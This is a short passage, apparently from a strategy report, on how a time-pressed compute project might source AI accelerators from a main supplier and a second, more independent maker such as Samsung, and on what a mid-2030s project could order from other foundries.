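For a project on a short timetable, the best plan is probably to buy most of the accelerators from one maker, do all the secret work on them and store enough parts for a year or more of repairs. The plan would also include a smaller order from a second maker, for public services and for rechecking results. AMD or Google could deliver the most computing power for this second order, but a modest number of Korean chips made by Samsung would add more independence, because they rely on neither TSMC nor the American designers. Chips built to run finished models would be good enough for public services and rechecking.

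A project planned for the mid-2030s has better choices. Its members could promise some of their future orders to Samsung, Rapidus or a European foundry now, while those companies are still deciding what to build.
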